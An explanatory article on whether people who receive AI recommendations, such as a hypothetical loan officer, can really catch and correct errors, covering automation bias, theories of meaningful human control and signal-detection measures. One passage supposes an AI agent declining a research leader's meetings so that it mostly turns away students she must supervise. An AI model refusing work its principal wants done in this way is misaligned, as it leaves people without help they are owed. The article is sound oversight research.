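# Human control over AI recommendations in joint decisions: what it requires and how it is tested

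## Why can a person have the final say and still lack control?

Human control over artificial intelligence (AI) recommendations is the ability of a person making a decision with an AI system's help to notice when its advice is wrong and correct it. This matters when an organisation shows its staff an AI system's answer and leaves the decision to them. A doctor may see a suggested diagnosis, a loan officer a credit score, or a military commander a proposed course of action. The person's final say may not protect against the system's errors, though organisations and lawmakers often count on it to do so. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of how people and machines share decisions, warns that a badly designed human role may do as much harm as having no human involved.

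### A loan officer and an AI system

A hypothetical loan officer at a bank handles forty applications a day. For each one, her screen shows the applicant's file and, above it, one word from an AI system, either "approve" or "refuse". That word is a recommendation, which is an answer, score or course of action that an AI system proposes to a person who decides. The officer then presses one button to approve the application or another to refuse it. This is a joint decision because she and the system both contribute to the outcome. If she chooses the option that the system did not propose, she overrides the recommendation.

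Whether she was right to override depends on the ground truth, meaning the correct answer as established independently. This is hard to obtain for loans, because the bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid but never whether a refused applicant would have. Some decisions have no later outcome to check them against, so researchers turn to experts. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) built a simulated hospital in which people had to allocate scarce beds, and asked a specialist to mark which decisions complied with the ethical guidelines. They acknowledged that such judgements are partly subjective.

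We also need to know how well the same or comparable people decide without the AI (the unaided baseline). Suppose the bank picks 100 old files for which a panel has settled the right answer, and asks the officer to decide them alone. She gets 80 right. The system gets 90 right, and the two do not always make mistakes on the same files.

| | System right | System wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer right when alone | 74 | 6 | 80 |
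| Officer wrong when alone | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

In six files, the officer would have decided correctly alone, but the recommendation is wrong. Following it would be overreliance, which means accepting a recommendation that is worse than what the person would have decided alone. In sixteen files, the recommendation is right and the officer would have been wrong alone. Rejecting it would be underreliance. An officer who always picked the better of the two answers would get 96 files right, and one who accepted every recommendation would get 90.

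A good joint result is poor evidence of control. By accepting every recommendation, the officer gets 90 of the 100 files right, ten more than she did alone. Yet she corrects none of the system's ten errors, and the bank could remove her without changing a single decision. On four of those ten files, she would also have been wrong on her own. Following the system there does not count as overreliance, because she would have done no better, but the applicant still has nobody to catch the error.

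### Three ways to share the work

The officer's bank has chosen one of several possible arrangements. Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) describe three in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, with the benefits and drawbacks they expected of each.

In the arrangement at the officer's bank, the AI advises and the person makes every decision. Van der Waa and colleagues expected people in this arrangement to feel in complete control, but also expected the advice to bias them without their knowing it. The arrangement saves the person no work, since she still decides every case. Under time pressure, she may also ignore any explanations that come with the advice.

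The person and the AI can also divide the cases. The system might settle routine applications alone and pass difficult ones to the officer, who can take back any file. This frees time for the files that need it. The sorting is the weak point, because someone or something has to recognise a difficult application before anyone has decided it, and Van den Bosch and colleagues caution that this may be harder than it seems. Checking the division also takes time. Van der Waa and colleagues foresaw that people could feel in control because they can change the division, yet lack the time to change it well.

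Under the last arrangement, the AI decides every case by following instructions the person gave beforehand. The officer might write down in January how to weigh income against debt, and the system would then process the year's applications. Her control lies in the instructions, so it depends on how well she foresaw the cases. Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025), in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, accept that this can be real control if the person correctly anticipated the situation. They imagine someone who sends a drone to photograph a village along a route that avoids its sacred buildings. If the drone meets a funeral procession, which the instructions don't cover, the person may lose control. The officer may lose control in much the same way if the town's main employer closes after she has written her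 rules.

Even when the AI only advises, the person's power over the decision varies widely. Chiodo and colleagues distinguish setups in which the person can only accept or block the machine's result, setups in which the person makes one real choice at the end, and setups in which person and machine go back and forth. In their example, a route planner can present one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or involve the driver from the start in deciding when and where to travel. Chiodo and colleagues favour the back-and-forth setup because each exchange reveals something about how the machine is reaching its result. They acknowledge that the more closely person and machine work together, the harder it is to establish whose contribution caused a mistake.

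A setup can also change from one kind to another. Chiodo and colleagues cite a court case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. On their reading, the system left a person a choice at the end, but the courts treated that person as only monitoring it. The loan officer with two buttons could also end up only monitoring.

### How the final say becomes empty

Even if the bank lets the officer override any recommendation, she needs time to review it, the relevant facts, the ability to judge them and a reason to keep checking in order to correct a wrong one. If she lacks any of these, her power to override is of little use.

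Time is the simplest requirement to check. Forty applications in an eight-hour day leave twelve minutes for each. If a proper reading takes twenty, a reviewer can examine at most twenty-four and must sign the other sixteen without a proper reading. Chiodo and colleagues describe a more extreme case, the 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The car had driven itself for 19 minutes and first warned its human driver 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver, who had been looking down, allegedly at a phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. Inattention contributed to the crash, but even an attentive driver would have had almost no time to respond to the warning.

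A person with the final say also needs enough information to judge the recommendation. The system may have drawn on years of account transactions, while the officer's screen shows only income, debts and address. If it recommends refusing an application that looks sound to her, she cannot tell whether it has made a mistake or detected something she cannot see, so overriding it would be a guess. She may also have information that the system lacks, such as that the applicant starts a better job next month. But unless she knows what the recommendation was based on, she cannot tell whether this should change the answer.

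Even with time and information, the officer may be unable to tell a good recommendation from a bad one. In the table, four of the system's ten errors are in files she would also have got wrong. With more time, she might get some of these right. Others may depend on patterns that no officer would recognise, and her review of those files would add a signature without correcting the error.

Finally, she may stop checking the files carefully. If the system is right nineteen times out of twenty, about two of her forty daily recommendations are wrong, and she has to check all forty files to find them. Few people keep that up for months. The result is what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over contrary evidence. It produces two kinds of error. The officer may approve a loan because the system recommended it, even though a payslip in the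 file contradicts the recommendation, or she may miss a forged payslip because the system did not flag it.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, found the bias in novices and experts, and in teams as well as individuals. It concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent the bias, though this does not rule out measures that reduce it. The review also covers complacency, the related habit of monitoring a system too little, which appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, as when an officer answers the telephone between files. In an earlier analysis of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley called this sort of overreliance "misuse" and listed failures of monitoring and biased decisions among its results. Their term is broader than overreliance as defined above, which depends on what the person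 would have decided alone.

Workplace pressure can take away the officer's control even when she has spotted the error. If the bank makes her justify every override in writing but not agreement, agreeing is easier. Chiodo and colleagues list too little power, lack of courage and inappropriate workplace requirements among the ways human oversight fails. In the Uber case they describe, criminal and civil liability fell on the driver, despite allegations that the company's technology and safety culture were at fault. They borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame and so shields a faulty system. The loan officer could end up in the same position, because her name is on every refusal, including those she had no means of judging.

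### Bainbridge's ironies

So far this section has treated the officer's abilities as fixed, but there is an old argument that they will not stay that way. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes this argument about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. A designer who thinks human operators are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them only the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. The operators must then watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

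Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. Someone who has spent years watching the automatic controls may have become inexperienced again. Yet they have to step in when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual. Knowledge also depends on use. People quickly recall what they use often, and they develop a working understanding of a process only by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on skills their operators had learned under manual control, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

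Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cited experiments on vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also called it "an impossible task" for the operator to check a computer that was installed because it does the job better than he does. He cannot follow its calculations as they happen, so he can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If his judgement was too weak for the task to begin with, it is unclear why anyone should prefer it now.

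Some of this does not apply to the bank. A loan officer has work to do on every file, so the half-hour limit does not apply to her directly, and she can put a puzzling application aside until the next morning. Bainbridge thought that people free of time pressure could be impressive problem solvers. The paper also bases its argument on other people's studies and includes no new experiment.

The point about knowledge does apply to bank officers. Bainbridge observed that an operator who follows a computer's advice gets no practice in thinking for himself. An officer who has seen "approve" or "refuse" above every file since her first day has never had to judge one without a recommendation. If the system also settles the routine applications, she loses the easy cases on which she might have learned to handle the hard ones. This lack of practice leads to the last of Bainbridge's ironies, that the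 most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

Fading skill also makes overreliance harder to measure. Suppose that after three years the officer's unaided score has dropped from 80 to 70, and that alone she would now correctly decide only two of the ten files the system gets wrong, down from six. Even if she accepts every recommendation, as she may always have done, her overreliance has fallen from six files to two, because there are fewer files she would have decided better by herself. Her ability to control the system has fallen too. A low overreliance figure can therefore mean that an officer is alert or that she has little skill left to contribute, and the bank needs a new unaided baseline to tell which is true.

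The bank also can't find out whether the officer has control just by asking her. Van den Bosch and colleagues distinguish felt control, which is how much control a person reports having, from actual control, which is how much their judgement determines the outcome. An officer may feel that every decision is her own while the AI's recommendation at the top of the screen determines nearly all of them. The remaining questions are what she would need, beyond the button, to have actual control, and how the bank, a regulator or a refused applicant could find out whether she has it.

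## What makes human control over a recommendation meaningful?

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, introduced it to that debate in 2013. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) describes the thinking behind it. Letting a machine use force with no human control seemed wrong, but so did counting every kind of human involvement as control. Someone who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, has no substantive control.

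Many governments welcomed the phrase "meaningful human control", partly because people without technical knowledge could understand it and partly because it let governments avoid the old dispute over what makes a machine "autonomous". People have since applied it to cars, hospitals and systems that advise on decisions, like the one at the loan officer's bank. Broadly, it means that people can steer a system by their own reasons and answer for the result, but Abbink and colleagues still consider its precise meaning an open question.

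### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) aim to give a full philosophical account of meaningful human control. They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of the control people need over their actions to be morally responsible for them. The theory requires that the process leading to an action respond to reasons and be the person's own. For example, a man with agoraphobia may see that someone in the street needs help and still be unable to go out. His mind produces his behaviour, but that behaviour barely responds to good reasons to act differently. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process by which people decide, and they adapt both requirements to people and machine together.

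Their tracking condition requires a decision-making system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Following Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, they take this to mean that if the reasons had been different, the system would have behaved differently. They illustrate this with an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. It did well only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf, so its good results did not show that it was tracking the animal.

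A credit system can go wrong in the same way. The bank's reason for refusing a loan is that the applicant probably cannot repay it. A system that has learned to refuse people from certain streets will look accurate as long as street and income are correlated, but it will wrongly refuse a well-paid applicant who moves to one of those streets. The condition covers the loan officer as well as the software, so the joint decision can still track the bank's reason if she notices the mistake and overrides it.

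The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and how its use may affect the world. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. The name comes from cases in which responsibility traces back to an earlier moment. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive.

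The same person must have both kinds of understanding, but an organisation can easily divide them between people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility for its use but overestimate what it can do. At the bank, the supplier's engineers might know that the system performs badly for self-employed applicants but think lending is the bank's business, while the officer knows she is responsible for her refusals but hasn't been told about the weakness.

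A decision can meet both conditions and still be bad. On this account, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack has control of it and is therefore to blame. A bank could likewise have full control of a system it uses to discriminate.

### Four properties for designers

Tracking and tracing are hard to build into a product. A team of engineers, computer scientists, philosophers and designers, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), tried to close that gap in *Meaningful human control*. They arrived at four properties by working backwards from the two conditions to what a designer could do about them:

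- The people and the AI system work within an explicitly defined domain, which covers the situations they can handle and the moral limits on what they ought to do.
- The people and the AI system have appropriate and compatible representations of the task, its context and one another's abilities.
- The relevant people have the ability and the authority to control the system, so that they can act on their responsibility.
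- Explicit links connect what the AI system does to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The defined domain extends an idea from self-driving cars, whose makers specify the roads and weather a car can handle. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add moral limits, because people can use a tool in ways they should not, such as using a hammer as a weapon. For the bank, the domain might include personal loans to adults with two years of accounts and exclude any use of an applicant's ethnicity.

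They explain the other properties with a fictional employer whose AI system scores job applicants' video interviews on facial expression, choice of words and tone of voice. If the system's measure of "teamwork" differs from what the employer means by it, the two representations are incompatible, and the score will mislead the employer even when the software works as intended. A manager who has the final say over hiring but only signs off the system's choices has authority without the ability to use it. The system's decisions also have to be linked to the people responsible for them. Whoever sets the pass mark should know at the time that this is a moral decision, and anyone who later investigates a rejection should be able to find out who set it.

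Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four properties necessary for control, but do not claim that together they guarantee it. They developed the properties through structured discussion among themselves and did not test whether systems with these properties let people catch more errors.

### Four conditions for the person at the screen

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) name four conditions that a human overseer must meet to reduce risk. Causal power is the ability to make a sufficient difference to the relevant part of the world. Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation in which she decides. Self-control is the ability to choose any of the available courses of action and follow it through. Fitting intentions are those that suit her role, which means wanting to reduce the risk while giving other interests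 their due.

Suppose the system recommends refusing a loan to a self-employed plumber because it treated his quarterly income as his annual income. His tax return is in the file. An officer who meets all four conditions reads it, spots the mistake and approves the loan.

Now suppose the officer lacks causal power. She judges the case correctly and presses "approve", but the bank's software sends every override to a queue that nobody reads, and after two days it applies the original recommendation, so the plumber still gets a refusal. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option, because the person only seems able to influence the result. They distinguish it from an option that is real but unattractive, such as stopping a whole production line.

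If the button works but the tax return is missing from her screen, she lacks epistemic access. The income figure looks low, the recommendation fits it, and she has no reason to object. Seeing the tax return would be enough for her to do better, even if she didn't understand the system's calculations. Sterz and colleagues accept that an overseer may be ignorant of much about a system, provided she knows enough to achieve her purpose.

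An officer can also have the document and the button but lack self-control. If the plumber's file is her fortieth of the day, she may look at the figure without taking it in. Sterz and colleagues say an overseer lacks self-control when she is too exhausted to concentrate, or when her job is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. An employer can therefore take away an overseer's self-control by designing her job badly.

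Finally, she may see the mistake and let it stand because the bank pays her by the number of files she closes or requires a written report for every override. Sterz and colleagues also warn that such reports can deter overrides. They describe a personnel manager who must both recruit the best candidates and keep the selection fair. When these goals seem to conflict, the manager's intentions may no longer fit the overseer's role. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies the four conditions to the overseer's job, suggests that satisfying work makes suitable intentions more likely, though it may not stop someone with ill intent.

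The plumber receives the same letter in all four versions of the story. When the officer lacks causal power, the bank could find her override in the unread queue. In each of the other three versions, its records show only that the system recommended refusal and the officer refused. The bank can't tell from those records whether it should add a document to the screen, shorten the officer's day or change how it pays her.

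The three accounts overlap a good deal. Ability and authority, in the designers' list, require much the same things as causal power, epistemic access and self-control. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Sterz and colleagues also draw on Fischer and Ravizza, so the accounts are not independent. The differences are more useful. Only Sterz and colleagues make the overseer's own intentions a condition, and only Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues require someone to write down where the system may be used and to record who decided what.

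### Approving each decision or giving instructions beforehand

In the weapons debate, Mary Ellen O'Connell and Peter Asaro held that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda argued instead that commanders keep enough control if they follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before they deploy the weapon, even if nobody approves the individual attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda in principle, because a person can control an outcome from a distance in time and space, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough in practice. A general would have to judge, among other things, the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place and the risk of enemy tampering, and he might not understand all this even if a rule required him to.

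In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue for control in advance. They write about AI agents, which carry out many steps without waiting for a person. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. If she approved every item, she might as well do the work herself. They propose that she write a "normative agenda", which sets out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the values it should weigh and when it must hand a matter back to her. She then inspects what it did and revises the agenda.

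Part of their argument also applies to recommendations. Suppose the agent declines meetings one at a time, each for a sensible reason, and by the end of the week most of the people it has turned away are students the research leader has a duty to supervise. No single refusal was wrong enough for her to notice. A loan officer who approves every decision herself could miss the same kind of pattern, for example if most of the self-employed applicants in a month were refused and each refusal looked defensible. Approving each case is therefore not always enough for control, whether or not it is necessary.

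Instructions, by contrast, work well for patterns that someone foresaw and badly for cases like that of the plumber whose income the system misread. Baum and colleagues accept this and present their proposal as an addition to intervention in individual cases. An organisation that uses recommendations is well placed to combine instructions with such intervention, because each file already goes to a person.

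### The officer or the organisation

Sterz and colleagues define effectiveness for an individual overseer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider the whole chain of people involved. On their account, a system may track the reasons of its designers or of legislators, and someone other than its operator may be the person who can answer for it. They discuss pilots, who by default defer to a collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency. Pilots should check beforehand that the equipment will let them do what they ought to do, but they have to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics for most of that check. If those people failed in their part, they may be responsible for an accident.

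Both views can mislead when applied to the bank. If control by anyone in the chain is enough, the bank can point to an engineer at the supplier who understands the system perfectly but has never seen an application, and so cannot help the plumber. If only the officer's control counts, an assessor may examine her attentiveness and overlook the manager who set her quota of forty files. The officer is usually the last person with a chance to correct a wrong recommendation before it does harm, but whether she is able to do so depends largely on other people's decisions. An assessment therefore has to cover both the officer and those decisions.

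Looking along the chain also raises the question of whose reasons the system should track. According to Baum and colleagues, Veluwenkamp (2022) argues in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that it should track the considerations that really count for or against a decision, which may differ from those that move the person. If an officer wants above all to leave by five, a system that helps her do so is not under meaningful control for that reason. But a good reason may be a reason for anybody, so the fact that the bank's decisions respond to an applicant's ability to repay does not by itself show who controls them. Baum and colleagues answer that people's roles give them particular reasons. The officer has a duty to assess the file, and the manager has a duty to give her time to do it. They concede that this answer works only where someone occupies such a role.

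### Predicting the AI's output

Human control over an AI system probably doesn't require predicting exactly what it will do, because hardly any system that learns could then be under human control. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues advise designers to make AI systems observable and predictable to the people who work with them, but they also point out that systems that learn may behave in new ways that even their programmers may struggle to foresee.

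Requiring an officer to predict every "approve" or "refuse" would also defeat the purpose of the recommendations, because she would gain nothing from seeing them. She only needs to know the kinds of case in which the system tends to fail and to recognise a wrong answer when one appears. A recommendation has no effect until she acts on it, so she still has control even when it surprises her.

The further people are from the individual decision, the more their control depends on prediction. Someone who gives instructions in advance has to predict much more, as the example of the drone and the funeral procession showed, and has to arrange for the system to hand back any cases the instructions don't cover.

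### Is the standard too vague to test?

All three accounts rely on words such as "sufficient", "appropriate", "relevant" and "proper". Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge critics who find the concept ill-defined. Liu and Xu (2025) report in their survey *Human-controllable AI* that nearly everyone supports meaningful human control as an ideal, but that it has no agreed definition, which makes it hard to use in legislation. The danger is that nobody could ever fail a requirement written in such loose terms. A bank whose officers catch none of the system's errors could still claim to give them sufficient information.

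Sterz and colleagues reply that they left the terms open on purpose, because what an overseer needs depends on the job. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button. For someone using software that ranks university applicants, the power to disregard the ranking and report a problem may be enough. Calling an overseer effective means that she is effective enough for her context. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly expect people to set a threshold for each purpose, and would want a care robot to respond more readily to a user's distress than a shop robot does.

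The terms can be made specific for a given task, with tests that someone could fail. The bank could count the officer's information as sufficient if experienced colleagues, given the same screen without the recommendation, decide at least 90 of 100 settled files correctly. It could count twelve minutes per file as sufficient if extra time does not improve those colleagues' decisions. It could check the officer's causal power by tracing a sample of overrides to the letters that applicants receive.

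But the reply shows only that the terms can be fixed, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much effectiveness a given context requires. Choosing 90 over 95 means deciding how many wrong decisions are tolerable, which no experiment can settle. The bank also has an interest in a low threshold, because checking costs money. The objection therefore still partly applies to any organisation that chooses its own threshold after seeing the results. It also matters legally, because Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems.

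### The reviewer who takes the blame

A more troubling objection is that talk of human control may do harm where the control is missing. It lets the bank assure customers and regulators that a person makes every decision, while that person takes the blame for the system's errors. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn against making people scapegoats in this way. They adopt a rule from earlier work on human-machine systems that a person should not have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. An officer with twelve minutes for a twenty-minute task has more authority over the loan than ability to judge it, so the bank should give her more time or hold her less responsible.

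Sterz and colleagues reach a similar result by definition. They hold that a person is morally responsible when she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control, and effective when she also has fitting intentions. An officer who lacks any of the first three is therefore not morally responsible for the errors she let through. This may not be a good defence in court, because Sterz and colleagues caution that legal definitions of responsibility vary and may differ from theirs.

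The tracing condition could be open to abuse. It requires someone to be aware that others may hold them responsible, and an organisation can easily create that awareness with a training course and a signature. Giving the same person a real understanding of the system is much harder. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist on both, and they say that tracing should ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent harm, as well as identify a culprit afterwards. An assessor who checks only whether staff know they are accountable could approve the arrangement the critics fear, in which staff are accountable for a system they don't understand.

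People seem to notice when they have no real choice. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of moral responsibility in human oversight, found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. These reports of how people felt cannot establish who was to blame. Baum and colleagues argue that someone who sets an AI agent's instructions must answer for what follows, even if they are not at fault, because they had an earlier chance to take precautions. The same reasoning would apply to the manager who set the quota at the bank.

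### From the conditions to a test

Tracking concerns what would have happened if the reasons had been different, which an experimenter can test by varying them. Suppose comparable officers see the plumber's file, some with the right recommendation and others with a deliberately wrong one, called a planted error. If nearly all of them approve the loan, their decisions are following the facts in the file. If they approve or refuse it depending on the recommendation, their decisions are following the system.

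An assessor can compare two rates over many files. The correction rate is the share of wrong recommendations that people replace with a right decision. The false override rate is the share of right recommendations that they reject. Tracking requires both a high correction rate and a low false override rate. An officer who rejected every recommendation would correct every error but be no more responsive to the facts than one who accepted every recommendation.

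It also helps to ask officers whether they think each recommendation is right. The share of wrong recommendations that they recognise as wrong is the detection rate. An officer without causal power or fitting intentions can notice the error in the plumber's case and still fail to correct it. An officer without epistemic access, or too tired to concentrate, will usually miss it. The bank should therefore check its override procedure and incentives if officers detect errors but don't correct them, and the screen, the workload or the officers' training if they detect few errors.

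The experimenter can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time. Allowing more minutes per file tests whether time was the obstacle, and adding a document tests whether information was. Authority is easier to check, because the experimenter can see whether an override changes the outcome. Intentions are the hardest to check, because nobody can observe them directly. But if corrections rise when the bank drops its written reports, the reports were probably discouraging corrections. To test for the awareness that tracing requires, the experimenter has to ask people questions as well as observe them. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) similarly combines measurements of how drivers behave in partially automated cars with questionnaires about how much control they experience.

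Suppose such a test finds that officers correct one of ten planted errors when they have twelve minutes per file, and six of ten when they have twenty minutes. The bank would then have good evidence that its quota causes wrong refusals. The test would not show who is responsible for what happened to the plumber, whether the manager who set the quota, the supplier who knew about the self-employed applicants, or the officer who signed the letter. That depends on what each had a duty to do and could have known, and on which view of responsibility one accepts.

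## How is the detection of AI errors measured?

Most measures of error detection start from a count of how often a person accepted or overrode right and wrong recommendations. An experimenter who planted the errors can make this count because she knows which recommendations were wrong. Suppose loan officer A decides 200 yes-or-no applications with an AI system's recommendation on her screen, and 20 of the recommendations are wrong. She overrides 16 of the wrong ones and 18 of the 180 right ones.

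| | Recommendation wrong | Recommendation right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A overrides | 16 | 18 | 34 |
| Officer A accepts | 4 | 162 | 166 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Her correction rate is 16 out of 20, or 80%, and her false override rate is 18 out of 180, or 10%. Both rates come from the columns of the table. The top row shows that only 16 of her 34 overrides, or 47%, were justified, because right recommendations are nine times as common as wrong ones. A manager who saw only the 47% might tell her to trust the system more, even though she catches four out of five of its errors.

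*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, an experiment in which people received an AI's advice while comparing faces, uses "overreliance" whenever a person accepts wrong advice and "underreliance" whenever a person rejects right advice. Narrower definitions also depend on what the person would have decided alone. Officer A accepted four wrong recommendations, but the table cannot show whether she would have decided those four files correctly without them.

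### Noticing an error and correcting it

The table records what the officer did. To measure her detection rate, the experimenter also has to ask her whether she thinks each recommendation is right. In a yes-or-no task, an officer who recognises a wrong answer knows the right one, so her detection and correction rates differ only if something stops her from overriding the recommendation.

Detection and correction rates can differ much more when there are several possible answers. Suppose the system proposes one of five interest rates and is wrong on 20 files. The officer says that 16 of these proposals are wrong. She changes 14 and lets two stand because changing them would mean writing a report. She picks the right rate in nine of the 14 and another wrong rate in the other five. Her detection rate is 80% and her correction rate is 45%. The bank could get two more files right by dropping the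 report, but it would have to train her in setting interest rates to get the other five right.

People can also correct errors without detecting any. An officer who accepts or rejects each yes-or-no recommendation by coin toss will correct about half of the wrong ones and overturn about half of the right ones.

Asking about every recommendation has a drawback, because the question may prompt the officer to check files she would otherwise have passed. An experimenter can test for this by asking only some officers and seeing whether they override the AI more often than the rest.

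### Sensitivity and criterion

An officer can raise her correction rate by getting better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones, or by overriding more often. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates these two causes. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed applying it to people who oversee AI systems. They call a person's ability to detect errors "sensitivity", and her tendency to report an error, given the evidence she perceives, "response bias". Her criterion is the point at which she considers the evidence strong enough to act.

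The theory imagines that each recommendation looks more or less suspicious to the officer. Wrong ones look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, because some errors look plausible and some right answers look odd. She overrides whenever her suspicion passes a certain level. If suspicion in each group follows a bell curve, and the two curves have the same width, her two rates are enough to calculate both quantities:

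d' = z(detection rate) − z(false override rate)

c = −½ [z(detection rate) + z(false override rate)]

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A share of 50% gives 0, a share of 80% gives 0.84 and a share of 10% gives −1.28. If officer A overrides every recommendation she believes to be wrong, her detection rate is 80%, the same as her correction rate. Her d' is then 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.12, and her c is −½ × (0.84 − 1.28), or about 0.22. If an officer's overrides don't match her beliefs about which recommendations are wrong, both rates must come from the same kind of response, either what she said about the recommendations or what she did with them.

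Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the two curves. It is zero for the officer who tosses a coin, and it grows as wrong recommendations become easier to distinguish from right ones. The criterion, c, is the officer's threshold for overriding a recommendation. When c is zero, she is as likely to miss an error as to reject a right answer. A positive value means she is reluctant to override, and a negative value means she overrides readily. Officer A is good at telling right recommendations from wrong ones and slightly reluctant to override.

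The sign of c depends on which response the researcher counts, so anyone comparing values of c across studies has to check this first. A negative c means a tendency to reject the AI's advice under the formulas above, but a tendency to accept it in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which models how people take advice from an AI.

The bank can interpret a low d' much as it would a low detection rate, and a high c as a sign that overriding the AI is troublesome. This is only a starting point, because Langer and colleagues argue that features of the task, the system and the person may affect both sensitivity and bias.

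They also apply the theory to unfair recommendations, which requires the experimenter to choose a standard of fairness before counting correct and false overrides. Suppose the system refuses a self-employed applicant whose income is slightly too low, and the officer overrides the refusal. If fairness means applying the same income threshold to everyone, this is a false override. If it means refusing similar shares of employed and self-employed applicants, the override may count as catching an error. The officer's d' could therefore be high on one standard and close to zero on the other, even though her decisions are the same.

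### Two officers with similar accuracy

Officer B accepts all of the same 200 recommendations and makes 180 right decisions, or 90%. Officer A makes 162 + 16 = 178, or 89%. By accuracy alone, Officer B does slightly better, even though she corrected no errors and Officer A corrected 16.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, divide the value of a recommendation system into two parts that explain this result. The first is the outcome if people followed every recommendation, and the second is the gain or loss when they depart from the recommendations. Following every recommendation gives 180 right decisions. Officer A gains 16 by correcting errors but loses 18 by rejecting right answers, so she ends with 178, two fewer.

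Now suppose that 40 of the 200 recommendations are wrong, perhaps because the bank has started lending in a region where the system performs poorly. If officer A's rates stay the same, she corrects 32 errors and overturns 16 correct recommendations, so she makes 176 right decisions. Her accuracy falls by one percentage point, to 88%. Officer B makes 160 right decisions, a drop of ten percentage points to 80%.

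If w is the share of recommendations that are wrong, officer A gets 0.8w + 0.9(1 − w) of her files right and officer B gets 1 − w, so they are equally accurate when w = 1/9. Officer B looks better when the share is lower, and officer A looks better when it is higher. A change in the system could therefore reverse a bank's ranking of its officers even if neither officer had changed.

Accuracy alone does not show how much control people have, and trying to maximise it can even reduce the number of errors they catch. Suppose officer A keeps her sensitivity of 2.12 but overrides only when she is much surer. If both kinds of mistake count equally, signal detection theory gives the most accurate criterion, c, as the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong recommendations, divided by d'. With nine right recommendations for each wrong one, c is about 1.04. She would then correct about 10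 of the 20 errors and wrongly override only about 3 right recommendations, making 187 decisions (93.5%) correctly. Her accuracy would be the highest of all, but half of the errors would reach applicants. *Beyond AI advice* similarly found in its model that taking more advice improves performance when the AI is more accurate than the person. Whether the bank should want officer A to be this reluctant to override depends on how much worse a wrong refusal is than a wrong approval, and on how many uncorrected errors it will tolerate.

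Officer B's d' can't be calculated directly, because both of her rates are zero and z(0) is minus infinity. *Interacting with fallible AI* handles such cases with the common method of adding 0.5 to every count, which gives officer B rates of 0.5 out of 21 and 0.5 out of 181. Her d' is then about 0.79, although she has shown no ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones, because the added 0.5 raises the rate more for the few wrong recommendations than for the many right ones. The same paper estimates a range of plausible values for each person instead of a single number, partly because its experiment had fewer trials with wrong advice than with right advice. For anyone like officer B, the raw counts are more informative than d'.

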